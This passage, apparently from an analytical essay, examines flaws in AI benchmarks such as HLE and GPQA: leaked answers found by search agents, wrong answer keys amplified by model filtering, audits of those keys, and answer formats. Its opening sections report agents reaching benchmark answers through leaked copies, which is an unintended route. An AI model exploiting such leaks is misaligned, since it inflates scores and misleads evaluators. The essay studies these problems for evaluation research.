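They ran Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research agent on six sets of medical questions. Only pages of the last kind reliably helped. On MedQA, a set drawn from US medical licensing exams, the agent's working answer was right 8% of the time just before it found such a page and 90% of the time just after. Results that only pointed to a question set made no consistent difference, so address checks like Han's can count hits that don't help the agent.

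The agent found full answers to 24% of the questions in MedMCQA (2022) and 1% of those in MedXpertQA (2025). MedMCQA is based on Indian medical entrance exams, and exam-preparation sites have copied it widely. Wang and colleagues conclude that older sets generally leak more, although MedQA dates from 2021 and Tongyi found full answers to only 3% of its questions.

The leak rate also depends on the searcher, as search resistance does. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions. An agent from the company Valyu, which seems to search mainly curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, did so for none of them. But it found 78% of the answers to PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles.

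A high leak rate doesn't always mean an inflated score, either. Gemini got 99% of those 100 questions right with search and 97% without, so it can't have gained much from the leaks.

The paper's main claim, that contamination inflates scores by up to 4%, is weaker than it sounds. The figure comes from 149 biology and chemistry questions in HLE. It seems to be the difference between the agent's score on all of them (24.8%) and its score on the 77 where no suspicious search result appeared (20.8%), but those 77 may have been harder. The agent found a full answer for only three of the 149 questions, so outright copying can account for at most two percentage points.

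Testers can limit the effect of leaked answers by blocking known copies and checking what the agent read. Anthropic corrected its BrowseComp scores this way after an improved check found more answers that Opus 4.6 had reached by unintended routes. There were 11 such cases in the run with several agents. When Anthropic blocked the leaked pages and reran those questions, eight answers were still right, and the score fell by only a quarter of a point.

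A few human participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues also came across HLE questions posted in full, so the researchers stopped collecting HLE answers early. Anyone who repeats GPQA's non-expert test today will have to deal with leaks too, because a good searcher may now find the answer key.

### When the non-expert has an AI assistant

The same study shows how well the questions resist non-experts who can use AI. They could consult several models at once, mainly from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and compare the answers. The models were from the first half of 2025 and are far behind current ones. The table gives average scores on two of the tests.

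| | Virology Capabilities Test | Human Pathogen Capabilities Test |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with web only | 5.1% | 10.4% |
| Experts with web, no AI | 22.2% | 31.0% |
| Novices with AI and web | 27.7% | 41.3% |

With AI, people with no training in biology overtook the experts on both tests, and on three of the four tests for which expert scores exist. The novices had more time per question, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to the experts. Still, both tests had resisted the same people when they had only the web, so the assistance clearly made the difference. (Zhang and colleagues report that AI made novices "4.16× more accurate" across all tasks. That number is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or about three and a half times.)

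However, the novices contributed little of their own. On most tests, the best model alone scored higher than novices who used it along with other models. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49% and novices with AI scored only 25%. About 83% of participants tried to verify what the models told them, but checking evidently didn't stop them from rejecting right answers or accepting wrong ones. When participants said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time.

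HLE was the main exception. Novices with AI scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best model alone, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended questions. The evidence for this is thin because the study used only 18 HLE questions, so 27.8% corresponds to five right answers, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13% to 51%. HLE was also the test for which participants had found questions online.

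It is also uncertain how far answering such questions carries over to practical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices did biology tasks in a real laboratory, about half with AI and half with only the internet. Most had studied science or engineering, so they were better prepared than the English and film graduates. Even so, AI gave no statistically significant advantage in completing the full set of core tasks, according to *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the team that ran the trial. However, the AI group did better on 16 of the 17 individual steps, so a larger trial might have found an effect.

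## What happens to the answer key when only questions that models fail are kept?

A model filter keeps a question when the models' answers differ from the writer's key. This can happen because the question is too hard for the models, which is what the organisers want, or because the models are right and the key is wrong. The filter treats both cases alike, so it keeps nearly every question with a wrong key and throws out most of the sound ones.

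### The arithmetic

Suppose writers submit 10,000 draft questions, and 5% of them have wrong keys. The models give the keyed answer to 85% of the questions with correct keys. They also give it to 5% of the questions with wrong keys, by luck or because they share the writer's mistake. The last column of the table shows the results if the models match 95% of the correct keys instead.

| | Drafts | Kept if models match 85% of sound keys | Kept if models match 95% of sound keys |
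|---|---|---|---|
| Sound key | 9,500 | 1,425 | 475 |
| Wrong key | 500 | 475 | 475 |
| Share with a wrong key | 5% | 25% | 50% |

The number of wrong keys hardly changes. The filter removes the sound questions that diluted them.

In general, let *a* be the share of sound keys that the models match, and *b* the share of wrong keys that they match. Then

odds of a wrong key after filtering = odds before × (1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*)

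The odds that an answer in the key is wrong start at 1 to 19. The filter multiplies them by about 6 if the model's accuracy, *a*, is 85% and by 19 if it is 95%, so better models make the problem worse. Adding more models to the filter also makes it worse, because HLE accepted a short-answer question only if every model failed it. If someone repeated HLE's procedure with today's models and equally careful writers, the answer key would probably contain a larger share of errors.

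Keeping only questions that models fail also favors questions with faults other than a wrong key. A missing condition, an ambiguous phrase, or a marking program that rejects an unexpected format can all cause a good answer to be marked wrong.

HLE's rules added to this problem by letting writers revise a question until the models failed. Even an honest writer can introduce a mistake with each revision, and a question with a mistake in it easily passes the filter. A writer who sees six models agree on a different answer should doubt the key, but HLE's rules counted the models as having failed.

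Even careful writers can produce a set with many errors. About 13,000 of HLE's 70,000 attempts (19%) passed the filter. If 15.4% of those had wrong keys, the organisers' final rate of expert disagreement, that would be about 2,000 questions, or 3% of all attempts. The true error rate among drafts was probably higher, since many attempts were repeats and reviewers later removed some bad questions.

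GPQA Diamond has a weaker filter of this kind, keeping only questions that most of the non-experts missed. Non-experts rarely match the key even when it is correct, so this rule raises the share of wrong keys only a little. The rule that expert validators must match the key lowers that share by much more. HLE's reviewers did not have to solve the questions. To get from 25% wrong keys back to the original 5%, they would have had to catch 84% of the questions with wrong keys without discarding any with correct ones. Starting from 50%, they would have had to catch 95%.

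If 25% of the keys are wrong, someone who answers every question correctly will score only 75%. In a sandwiching experiment, the wrong keys would also make a method look better than it is if it led people to stubbornly reject the model's correct answers.

### FutureHouse's audit and the organisers' reply

FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, noticed suspicious answers while testing an agent on HLE. It used a literature agent and human experts to audit 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions, and reported in July 2025 that published work contradicted the official answer for 29% of them (±3.7 percentage points). The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes these answers as "incorrect or misleading". FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

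Phan and colleagues closed their bug bounty on March 21, 2025. FutureHouse's figure from four months later suggests that the public missed many errors. That isn't surprising, since few people are both able to judge a question about an obscure protein and willing to do it unpaid.

In September 2025 the organisers responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, which found disagreement on about 18%, or 25% if a single dissent was enough to count. Counting single dissents therefore accounts for seven of the eleven points between 18% and 29%, and brings the organisers' figure very close to the bottom of FutureHouse's range.

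Differences in what counts as an error may explain the rest. FutureHouse compared the answers with published work and objected to those that the published evidence contradicted. Published work may not cover a contributor's own experiments, and the contributor may be right. But a model that follows the published evidence will still be marked wrong, and nobody outside the contributor's laboratory can tell whether it should be.

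A more convincing defence, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, is that some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible option. A reviewer who looks for a source that proves one answer outright may then reject the best option. The defence holds only if the question explicitly asks for the most plausible option.

The organisers also note that disagreement tends to be higher in health and medicine, and that HLE's overall rate of 15.4% is similar to that of other well-known benchmarks. When they published HLE, the best models scored below 10%, so errors at that rate had little effect on how people read the results. The top score on the organisers' leaderboard is now 54.8%, and the errors make up a good part of the gap between that score and 100%.

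### HLE-Verified

A team at Alibaba and its Qwen model group then checked the whole set. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, divided the 2,500 questions into three groups:

- 668 sound questions, which they kept unchanged
- 1,143 faulty questions, which they revised
- 689 uncertain questions, which they could neither confirm nor repair

The review had two stages. In the first, outside specialists judged the question, the answer and the writer's explanation separately, and AI models tried each question eight times, which showed where they consistently disagreed with the key. In the second, in-house experts weighed both kinds of evidence and approved a question only if they had positive reason to think it was sound. They could therefore reject a question even if nobody had found a fault in it.

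In the second stage, two independent teams of experts proposed repairs to each faulty question that seemed fixable. The repairs had to preserve what the question was meant to test. Models generated further proposals, and the in-house experts chose or combined them.

More than 27% of HLE may be correct. The second stage covered only mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, which leaves out about 550 of the 2,500 questions. Humanities questions that failed the first stage generally ended up in the uncertain group, whatever their quality. Many of the 1,143 revisions also changed only the writer's explanation, which isn't used in marking.

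Zhai and colleagues don't state how many revisions could affect a score, but their results allow an estimate of the share. GPT-5.2 gained 38.04 points on the questions whose statement or answer they changed, and 9.95 points on the full text-only set. If the changed questions account for all of the gain on the full set, they make up 9.95/38.04, or 26%, of that set. The results for four of the other six models give the same figure to the nearest percentage point. This share corresponds to roughly 560 questions, which is still a large number but about half what the headline suggests.

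### What the faults look like

One question asks where the damage is in a patient with a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which moves the eye and lifts the eyelid. The original answer was the reticular formation, a network that runs through the brainstem. The auditors changed it to the midbrain, which contains the nerve's nucleus. A model that gave this textbook answer would have been marked wrong under the original key, and the filter would have counted that as evidence that the question was difficult.

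A physics question concerns excitons. An exciton is an electron bound to the gap that another electron has left behind, and its binding energy is the energy needed to pull the two apart. The writer confused this with two related quantities, the material's band gap and the energy at which the exciton absorbs light, and arrived at a negative "Rydberg energy". The Rydberg energy sets the scale of the binding energies, so a negative value makes no physical sense. In the corrected version, the binding energy of the lowest level is 2 electronvolts. The standard formula for a two-dimensional material is

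binding energy of level *n* = Rydberg energy / (*n* − ½)²

For the lowest level, (1 − ½)² is ¼, so the Rydberg energy is a quarter of 2 electronvolts, or 0.5 electronvolts. For the third level, (3 − ½)² is 6.25, so the binding energy is 0.5/6.25 = 0.08 electronvolts, which agrees with the auditors' corrected answer.

A computer science question is harder to judge. It concerns speculative decoding, a way to speed up language models. A "draft" model proposes the next piece of text, and a "target" model accepts it with probability

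min(1, *P*(target)/*P*(draft))

where the two *P*s are the probabilities that the models assign to that piece. The question asks what acceptance rate to expect when the same model plays both parts. The two probabilities are then equal, the ratio is 1, and the target accepts everything. But the key said that the rate would be less than 1, because graphics chips use different routines for drafting and checking, and these round numbers slightly differently.

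The auditors changed the answer to exactly 1 and accused the writer of confusing the algorithm with the hardware. Their answer is right for the algorithm, but an engineer who ran the test on a real machine might well see a rate just under 1, which is probably what the writer had in mind. The question needed a few more words to make clear which was meant. This sort of trick tends to defeat models because they are likely to give the standard answer.

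In other cases the fault was in the question. A chemistry question asked solvers to work out what a complex of three proteins and three lipids contained, but it gave the wrong molecular masses, so the calculation could not work. Checking the answer alone would not have fixed this. With the right masses, each lipid weighs 1,501 daltons, which fits cardiolipin.

### What the corrections did to scores

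Zhai and colleagues report an average gain of 7 to 10 points on the whole set and 30 to 40 points on the questions whose statement or answer they revised. The table shows five of the models, which date from late 2025 and early 2026.

| | Whole set, original | Whole set, corrected | Revised questions, original | Revised questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
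| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Zhai and colleagues worry that errors distort comparisons between models, but in their results no model overtook another after the corrections. Some gaps did change. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 was 8.5 points behind GPT-5.2 on the original set and 6.9 behind on the corrected one. The original HLE scores therefore ranked these models in the same order as the corrected set, but understated how much expert knowledge all of them had.

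The weaker models scored much higher on the repaired questions than on the rest of the set. Grok 4.1 scored 43% on the repaired questions, and its overall score implies only about 24% on the others. The selection effect would produce this gap, since many of the repaired questions passed the filter because their answer keys were wrong, while the others passed because they were hard.

But the simplest version of the selection effect predicts a much bigger difference. In the worked example, the filter's models match 85% of sound keys, so once someone corrects a bad key, models should get that question right about 85% of the time. The models in the table are far stronger than the ones HLE used for filtering, yet they got only 43 to 53% right. One likely reason is that writers make more mistakes on hard questions, so the drafts with bad keys were harder than average. HLE's reviewers also rejected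 questions that looked too easy, and some of the repaired keys may still be wrong. The filter therefore probably didn't cause all of HLE's errors, since writing questions at the limit of one's own knowledge also produces them.

### Reasons to doubt the auditors

Published work can be wrong, and papers contradict each other, so an audit that relies on the literature will reject some correct answers. This matters less than it may seem, because HLE's rules called for unambiguous answers that specialists in the field would accept. If the literature is divided, the question breaks that rule even if its writer turns out to be right.

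Some of the corrections in HLE-Verified were to notation, formatting or terminology. Such errors made up 95% of the faults in question statements in computer science and 57% in chemistry. They can matter, since a lost minus sign in a formula changes the problem, but many may have been cosmetic. In the answer key, however, most of the faults in all five fields were wrong answers. The share was 97% in biology and medicine and 89% in mathematics.

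A more serious problem is that both audits used AI models to find errors in a test of AI models. If auditors rely on models to decide which answers are right, the corrected key will shift towards the models' answers, and scores will rise whether or not the key is more accurate. This would also explain why models did so well on the repaired questions.

Zhai and colleagues write that they used models' answers only as supporting evidence and didn't count agreement among models as proof. However, they give models quite a large role in their published instructions. In one, they ask a model to work out the correct answer as a "problem-repair expert", and in another, to choose among candidate repairs as "the final adjudicator". It isn't clear how often the human experts overruled these choices.

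Alibaba also had an interest in the outcome because its own models were among those tested. There is no sign that it gained from this. Qwen3-Max-Thinking improved by 8.2 points on the whole set, less than most of the other models.

In a fairer test, specialists would solve a random sample of the repaired questions without seeing the old key, the new key, or any model's answer. If their answers mostly matched the new key, the suspicion would largely disappear.

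### Remedies and what they cost

Organisers can remove wrong keys by checking each one, either before or after the models see the question. Suppose a check catches 80% of wrong keys and rejects no sound ones. In the 85% example, the final set has about 6% wrong keys whether organisers run the check before or after the filter.

By Rein's rough figures, GPQA spent about $50 per question on two blind expert validators. At that rate, checking all 70,000 attempts would have cost HLE $3.5 million. Checking only the 13,000 that passed would have cost $650,000, which is still more than HLE's entire $500,000 prize pool.

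The advantage of checking first is that, if the organisers approve a question and then forbid changes, the writer can't introduce a new mistake while trying to defeat the models. But the organisers could get most of this benefit more cheaply by letting writers revise freely and then sending the final wording to specialists.

Those specialists should solve the question blind. Unlike the model filter, blind solving keeps the questions where the solver agrees with the key. In the set with 25% wrong keys, if a specialist matches 70% of the sound keys and 5% of the wrong ones, keeping only the matching questions reduces the share of wrong keys to about 2%.

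This also removes 30% of the sound questions, which will tend to be the hardest ones. Those are hard to give up in a set meant to test the limits of human knowledge. The organisers could instead have the specialist and the writer discuss each disagreement, which saves more questions but takes longer and brings back the risk that the writer simply persuades the specialist.

HLE's organisers have kept correcting the set since publication in a separate version called HLE-Rolling. Phan and colleagues report that a year of internal checks and outside experts' comments went into it before the September 17, 2026 release. The organisers want researchers to switch to it once models reach the original set's "noise ceiling", the point at which errors in the answer key prevent higher scores.

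Rolling correction spreads the work over time and draws on people who happen to know about a particular question. But it also changes the question set, so a model's score on the September version can't be compared with an older model's score on the original unless someone runs the older model again.

The organisers also replaced some easy questions in HLE-Rolling with harder ones from their private set. If they judged difficulty by which questions current models fail, they applied a second, stronger model filter, and the replacements may contain a larger share of wrong keys than the questions they replaced. Blind solving would be most useful on these replacements.

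The easiest remedy is to use the models to find errors in the key. When a strong model confidently disagrees with the key, the key is worth rechecking. The results of HLE-Verified support this. On the revised questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error (the gap between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy) fell from 63 to 28 after the corrections. Much of the model's apparent overconfidence came from correct answers that had been graded as wrong because of errors in the key.

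Confidence is less useful for finding faulty questions than for finding faulty answers. The models were about 2 to 11 points less confident when the question itself contained an error than after the error was fixed. Low confidence may therefore mean that a question is badly worded, but it may just as well mean that the question is hard.

The method also needs models whose confidence tracks their accuracy. The models in HLE's original filter would have been little help. The organisers report calibration errors for some of them, all between 83 and 89, and these models were highly confident on almost every question, including the many they got wrong. One of the three top-scoring models on the organisers' leaderboard now has a calibration error of 20.

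Running the models costs little, but a specialist still has to examine each question they flag. This kind of search also finds only the errors that lower the models' scores. If a writer and the models make the same mistake, the models' answers match the wrong key, nobody reviews the question, and the score stays too high. Auditors who rely on this method should therefore also check a random sample of the answers marked correct, even though most of those checks will find no errors.

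## Should answers be chosen from a list or written out?

GPQA gives four options for every question, while about three quarters of HLE's questions need a short written answer. The format affects how large the gap between experts and non-experts looks, because people who don't know an answer can still pick the right one from a list. Written answers remove most of this help, but someone has to decide whether "2.9" matches an answer key of "2.88".

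### Correcting for guesses

The earlier correction for guessing extends to any number of options. If people choose at random whenever they don't know the answer, the share of answers they do know is

(score − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

where *k* is now the number of options. For GPQA's four options, it gives the figures already used: 65% becomes about 53% for experts, and 34% becomes 12% for non-experts.

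Guessing helps non-experts more, since they have more questions to guess on. The table shows how two groups who know 53% and 12% of the answers would score in different formats.

| Format | Non-experts | Experts | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 56% | 77% | 21 |
| Four options | 34% | 65% | 31 |
| Ten options | 21% | 58% | 37 |
| Written answer | 12% | 53% | 41 |

But people rarely guess blindly. Someone who knows none of the answers but can always rule out one wrong option out of four will score 33%, so GPQA's non-experts may have known almost nothing outright. Experts who know 30% of the answers and can narrow the rest down to two options will score 65%. If both groups guessed this way, written answers would give scores of about 30% for experts and 1% for non-experts, a gap of 29 points instead of 41. The GPQA scores alone can't show which estimate is closer to the truth.

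The correction for guessing can also understate what people know. A well-written wrong option attracts people with partial knowledge, who may then score below 25% and get a negative corrected score. Selecting questions has the same effect. Pure guessers would average 17% on the questions that passed Diamond's filter, which the correction turns into −11%.

### How a list helps people who don't know the answer

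People can eliminate options with fairly basic knowledge. A student who can't predict the product of a reaction may notice that one option has too many carbon atoms. People can also work backwards from the options. Solving *x*³ − 4*x* = 15 takes some algebra, but checking whether 3 works takes only arithmetic (27 − 12 = 15).

Sometimes the wording of the options is enough to identify the right one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. One question asks which structures bacteria lack. The right option lists six structures, and each of the nine wrong ones lists three. Another question asks for the total change in entropy when nitrogen gas expands. The right answer is 0, the only option without a unit.

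A list of options can also help a model answer correctly despite a small error in its calculation, because it can choose the option nearest its result. Google's Gemma 3 did this on the nitrogen question, but its error was too large. It calculated the entropy that the gas gains, 2.88 joules per kelvin, and left out the equal loss in the surroundings. No option matched, so it chose the nearest one, 3.2, which was wrong.

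Experts benefit from a list of options too, because they know to check their work when their result isn't on it. Chandak and colleagues saw models do the same, and all the models they tested wrote longer responses when they had options.

Teachers have rules for avoiding giveaways, such as making every wrong option plausible and every option fit the question's grammar. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) used AI models to check question sets against 19 such rules. They found that the extra options OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo wrote for MMLU-Pro made the test harder, but some were implausible and others were correct. A second correct option is probably worst for experts, who are the most likely to recognise it.

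### Answering without seeing the question

Chandak and colleagues measured how much the options reveal about the answer by training a small model, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, to choose the right option without seeing the question. They trained it on one part of each set and tested it on another. The last column gives the results after the correction for guessing.

| | Options | Score without the question | Corrected score |
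|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA (a much larger set modelled on GPQA, made with AI help) | 10 | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10 | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA, second version (popular misconceptions) | 2 | 83% | 66% |

TruthfulQA had cut its options to two because solvers could score well on the first version by picking the odd one out, but this evidently didn't solve the problem. GPQA also took explicit measures against such shortcuts, but the result for SuperGPQA suggests that such measures are hard to maintain when a set grows with AI help.

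These scores show that right and wrong options differ in ways a program can learn from many examples, but not that a person could learn them from a few dozen questions. Without such training, even Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro.

A model that answers correctly without seeing the question may also be using real knowledge. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the answer options from three question sets. All 12 models beat chance, and GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions. The researchers then read 180 of the models' explanations for ARC. Some choices were shallow, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, eliminated options or worked out what the question must have been. When they tried to reconstruct the question, their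 version matched the real one in 83% of the cases they answered correctly and 9% of those they answered wrongly.

A model's explanation may not reflect how it chose its answer, though these explanations passed three standard checks. If they are roughly accurate, a high score without the question doesn't necessarily mean the set is flawed. An outsider probably couldn't reconstruct a graduate chemistry question from four molecules, so reconstructing the question would widen the gap between experts and non-experts. Odd-one-out cues are the bigger concern, and they are often easy to fix. One ARC question asked what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the right answer, a car engine, was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers changed the car engine to a gas stove, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro no longer picked the right answer without the question.

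Options still help when the question is visible. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested 27 models on questions with and without options. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher with options, which is more than guessing can explain. When models that reason at length before answering succeeded with options but failed without them, only about 23% of those successes came from picking the option nearest to a wrong result. Strict marking may explain part of the gap, because the program that compared written answers with the key may have rejected some correct ones.

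Adding options is not a reliable fix either. After correcting for guessing, Raman and colleagues found that most models shown only the options scored lower on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, but Chandak's trained model scored higher. Both results make sense if the wrong options GPT-4 Turbo added to MMLU-Pro share a style that a model can recognise only after seeing many examples.

### What happens when people write their answers

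The best evidence from human test-takers comes from medical exams. In *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions* (2023), Mee, Pandian and colleagues randomly assigned medical students to see each question with or without answer options. No student saw the same question both ways, and the scores typically counted toward their grades. The short-answer versions were generally harder, took much longer, and were slightly better at separating strong students from weak ones.

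Mee and colleagues conclude that the extra time written questions take outweighs their advantage, because fewer of them fit in an exam of fixed length. The extra time matters less for a set like GPQA, where an expert may spend 15 minutes on a question and typing the answer adds little to that.

Other evidence is consistent with this but limited. *Very short answer questions vs. multiple choice questions in health professions education* (Sher, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) pooled scores from six groups of students in three studies. Students scored lower on written questions on average, but the difference was statistically significant only after the researchers dropped one group that had done better on them. None of this work compares specialists with people from another field, so it can't show how much GPQA's gap would change if answers were written out.

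Written answers would also make expert agreement more convincing, because two experts who guess are much less likely to write the same number or molecule than to pick the same option.

But many questions don't work without their options. Mee and colleagues started with 100 questions and reported on 71, after physicians removed those that became ambiguous. "What is the best next step in diagnosis?" has a clear answer when the options are five lab tests. Without them, a student could reasonably suggest a scan or a physical examination. Two of Chandak's team went through the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond and judged that only 126 were specific enough to answer without options and had a single right answer.

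### Marking written answers

Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching. The test-taker sees only the question and writes an answer, and a second model compares it with the key. The second model doesn't need to be able to solve the question, only to judge whether the two answers mean the same thing.

One test of these grading methods used MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers software can check exactly. Scores show how well each method agreed with the software, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 when it compared written answers with the answer key. DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, scored 0.98 with the key and 0.72 without it. Multiple choice scored only 0.26, mostly because the model under test often picked the right option for problems it got wrong in writing.

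GPQA Diamond has no such software, so the two team members compared 792 answers from four models with the answer key by hand. Recent models used for matching answers to the key agreed with the two members about as well as the members agreed with each other. On the 126 questions suitable for written answers, models scored more than 20 points lower when they wrote out answers than when they chose from options, and the best written score was about 60%. A model that answered 60% of the questions correctly and guessed blindly among four options on the rest would score only about 70%, so the options must have helped in other ways too.

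The two people who marked answers by hand weren't specialists in every subject and could only compare answers with the key, so neither they nor the matching models would catch a wrong key. The researchers also didn't test responses designed to fool the matcher. Their instructions allowed a response to contain "additional possible correct answers", so a model might score higher by listing several answers.

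HLE's organisers mark written answers in much the same way. OpenAI's o3-mini extracts the final answer from each response and compares it with the key, with instructions not to solve the problem itself. This method handles equivalent forms of an answer well. In the organisers' example, o3-mini shows that a trigonometric expression in the response equals a quite different-looking one in the key. A character-by-character comparison would have marked the response wrong.

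Precision is harder to settle. The organisers tell o3-mini to accept numbers "within a small margin of error" but don't say how small. Suppose the key is 2.88:

- Chandak's matcher allows an error of up to 1%, so it accepts 2.885 and rejects 3.
- Raman's program rounds the key to as many figures as the response has, so it accepts 3 and rejects 2.885.
- HLE's grader has to use its own judgement on both.

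Scale AI acknowledges on its HLE leaderboard page that different grading models and instructions can change results in such cases, and it asks researchers to publish which ones they used. This probably has little effect on the total score when most answers are words or whole numbers. It matters more in physics or engineering, where a disagreement over rounding can be mistaken for a lack of expertise.

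Written answers also suited HLE's model filter, because lucky guesses are much rarer on written questions than on multiple-choice ones. If six models guess independently among five options, two or more will be right about a third of the time, and the filter would then reject the question.

Testing companies have also moved toward written answers. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists GPQA Diamond and the original HLE as legacy tests. Its current index includes HLE-Diamond, whose 1,000 questions all require written answers, which a model checks against the answer key.

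### Two options and a judge

Oversight experiments often use two options because a debate needs one answer for each debater to defend. A judge who learns nothing will score about 50%, which makes results easy to read, but having only two options also makes differences look small. In the two-option experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people scored 55% alone and 71% with the model, while the model's direct answers scored 75%. Correcting for guessing changes these scores to 10%, 42% and 50%, which doubles the gap between the assisted people and the model from four points to eight.

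A bigger problem is that the judge knows one of the two answers is right. If one debater's argument fails, the judge can choose the other answer without understanding it. Outside an experiment, a person usually has a single answer from a model, and any alternative they think of may be wrong too.

Chandak and colleagues explain why judging a single answer is harder than choosing from a list. Anyone who can reliably tell whether an answer is right can also choose from a list by checking each option. The reverse doesn't hold, because choosing the best option only works if one of them is correct.

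They also found that when strong models marked written answers without the answer key, more than 80% of their errors were accepting wrong answers. A two-option test can't reveal a tendency to accept everything, because the judge has to reject one of the options.

The options may also reveal the answer, as they did in TruthfulQA. Researchers can check this by asking some judges to choose without a debate and others to choose after seeing only the options. They should also choose carefully which of GPQA's three wrong options to keep, because if the judge can dismiss it at once, the debate will look more useful than it was.

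### Formats in between

A compromise is to ask for a written answer first and show the options afterwards. Raman and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores were still a good indicator of models' written performance if the models did all their reasoning before seeing the options. The same approach could work with human validators. The difference between their written and multiple-choice scores would show how much the list had helped, and researchers could still mark the final choice automatically.

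Question writers can also replace the right answer with "none of the above" in some questions, so that solvers can't assume one of the listed answers is correct. When Raman and colleagues did this, most models' scores dropped, some by as much as 15 points. But someone can get such a question right by rejecting the other options, without knowing the real answer.

The Virology Capabilities Test instead asks for every true statement in a list and gives no credit for a partly correct selection. This can considerably widen the gap between experts and non-experts. If experts judge 90% of statements correctly and non-experts 60%, and each question has four statements, the experts will get 0.9⁴ = 66% of the questions right and the non-experts 0.6⁴ = 13%. The rule also lowers experts' scores. They scored 22% on that test, roughly what people would get if they judged 70% of statements correctly.

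A judge can also assess a full worked solution, which is closest to what people overseeing a model would have to do. *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (2026) uses a version of this for GPQA Diamond, with a model as the judge. The judge marks the chosen option and the reasoning separately, so a right answer that rests on invented facts or unsupported elimination doesn't get full credit for its reasoning. But the instructions give the judge only the correct option, so it has to assess the steps from its own knowledge. To test human judges this way, researchers would first need experts to mark the errors in each solution, which takes much longer than marking one option as correct.

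## Do the questions test what people know or how they reason?

A question is recall-bound for a solver who lacks a particular fact and would answer immediately if given it. It is reasoning-bound for a solver who could not reach the answer even with every relevant fact. HLE has questions of both kinds.

### Six tendons and five squares

The hummingbird question depends on recall. *Superminds Test* (2026) prints it in full but presents it as mathematics, although it is about anatomy. The question describes a small oval bone, one of a pair in the tail, embedded in the sheet of tendon where the depressor caudae muscle attaches. It asks how many paired tendons the bone supports, and the answer is six.

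A non-expert with a search engine can understand the question's wording in ten minutes. A sesamoid is a bone embedded in a tendon, like the kneecap, and the depressor caudae pulls the tail down. But nothing in the question implies the answer, six, so they must either find a description of this bone in the anatomical literature or guess.

A sample question in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), also attributed to HLE, is reasoning-bound. It asks how many solutions this equation has in non-negative whole numbers:

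*x*₁² + *x*₂² + *x*₃² + *x*₄² + *x*₅² = 2024

The answer is 29,010. A searcher will soon find Jacobi's four-square theorem, which says that the number of ways to write *n* as a sum of four squares is eight times the sum of those divisors of *n* that are not multiples of 4. But the theorem covers four squares instead of five, and it counts 3² and (−3)² as different. Someone with mathematical training can get from there to the answer:

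1. Choose the fifth number. It can be anything from −44 to 44, because 45² is already 2025.
2. Subtract its square from 2024 and apply the theorem to what is left.
3. Add up the results for all 89 choices. This gives 890,400 solutions, including those with negative numbers.
4. Correct for the signs. A solution without zeros appears 2⁵ = 32 times in that total, one with a single zero 16 times, and one with two zeros 8 times. (No solution has more zeros, because 2024 is neither a square nor a sum of two squares.)
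5. Count the solutions with zeros separately. There are 1,740 with one zero and 420 with two, which leaves (890,400 − 16 × 1,740 − 8 × 420)/32 = 26,850 without any. The three numbers add up to 29,010.

The theorem is easy to look up, but the solver still has to apply it. The difficulty also depends on the solver's tools, since someone who can write a few lines of code can check every combination without using any theory.

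### Many questions need both

The exciton question in HLE, for example, takes a formula that physicists remember and then some arithmetic. For such questions,

chance of a right answer = chance of having the fact × chance of completing the steps once you have it

If a solver has a 60% chance of knowing the facts a question requires and a 60% chance of reasoning correctly from them, they will be right 36% of the time. Their score alone doesn't show whether knowledge or reasoning is holding them back.

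The same question can also be recall-bound for one person and reasoning-bound for another. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* has an economics question about two identical firms that each pay 30 to make a unit of a product. The market price is 120 minus their combined output, and the question asks how much each firm produces in equilibrium. An economics student may simply remember the formula, (120 − 30)/3 = 30. Someone who has never seen it can work out that the first firm's profit is *q*₁(120 − *q*₁ − *q*₂ − 30), which is highest when 90 − 2*q*₁ − *q*₂ = 0. The firms are identical, so 90 = 3*q*, and each produces 30. (The paper attributes this question to HLE too, which is surprising, because the models in HLE's filter should have found it easy.)

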